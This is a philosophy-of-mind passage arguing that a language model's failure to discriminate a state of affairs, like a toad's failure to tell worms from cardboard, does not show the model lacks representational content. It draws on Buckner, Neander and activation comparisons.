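The best-known argument that the toad does not represent food is that it fails to distinguish worms from worm-like cardboard. The corresponding argument about a language model is that it cannot represent Poland's capital if it would still answer "Warsaw" when everyone wrote that Warsaw was the capital but it wasn't.

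People would fail the same test. Someone who had not heard about the move would also go on saying "Warsaw", but their belief would still be about the capital, so it would now be false. Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty", and the natural explanation is that she mistook it for a cat, not that her word covered tigers too. So a failure to discriminate limits what a state can represent only for some kinds of state, if any. Neander applies her limit only to perception, where it is much more plausible.

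People can also keep a representation after losing an ability it once depended on. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) mentions content that people acquire through teaching or by deferring to others, and content they keep after losing the mechanism by which they learned it. Similarly, if a language model no longer learns, its present inability to correct a state does not show that training never gave that state its content.

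Even for perception, behaviour alone is weak evidence of a limit on what a system can distinguish. The experiments with repeated dummies showed that a toad may hunt two objects equally readily and still be able to tell them apart. To show that the toad's visual system cannot distinguish worms from matching cardboard, an experimenter would have to record from the pathways that could carry the difference, not only from T5(2) cells, and find the same activity for both. With a language model, researchers can compare every activation directly. If two situations give a text-only model exactly the same input text, its activations cannot differ between them, apart from any randomness in its processing. But this shows only that the model cannot use that text to tell the situations apart, and it might be able to do so if someone gave it the news from Kraków.
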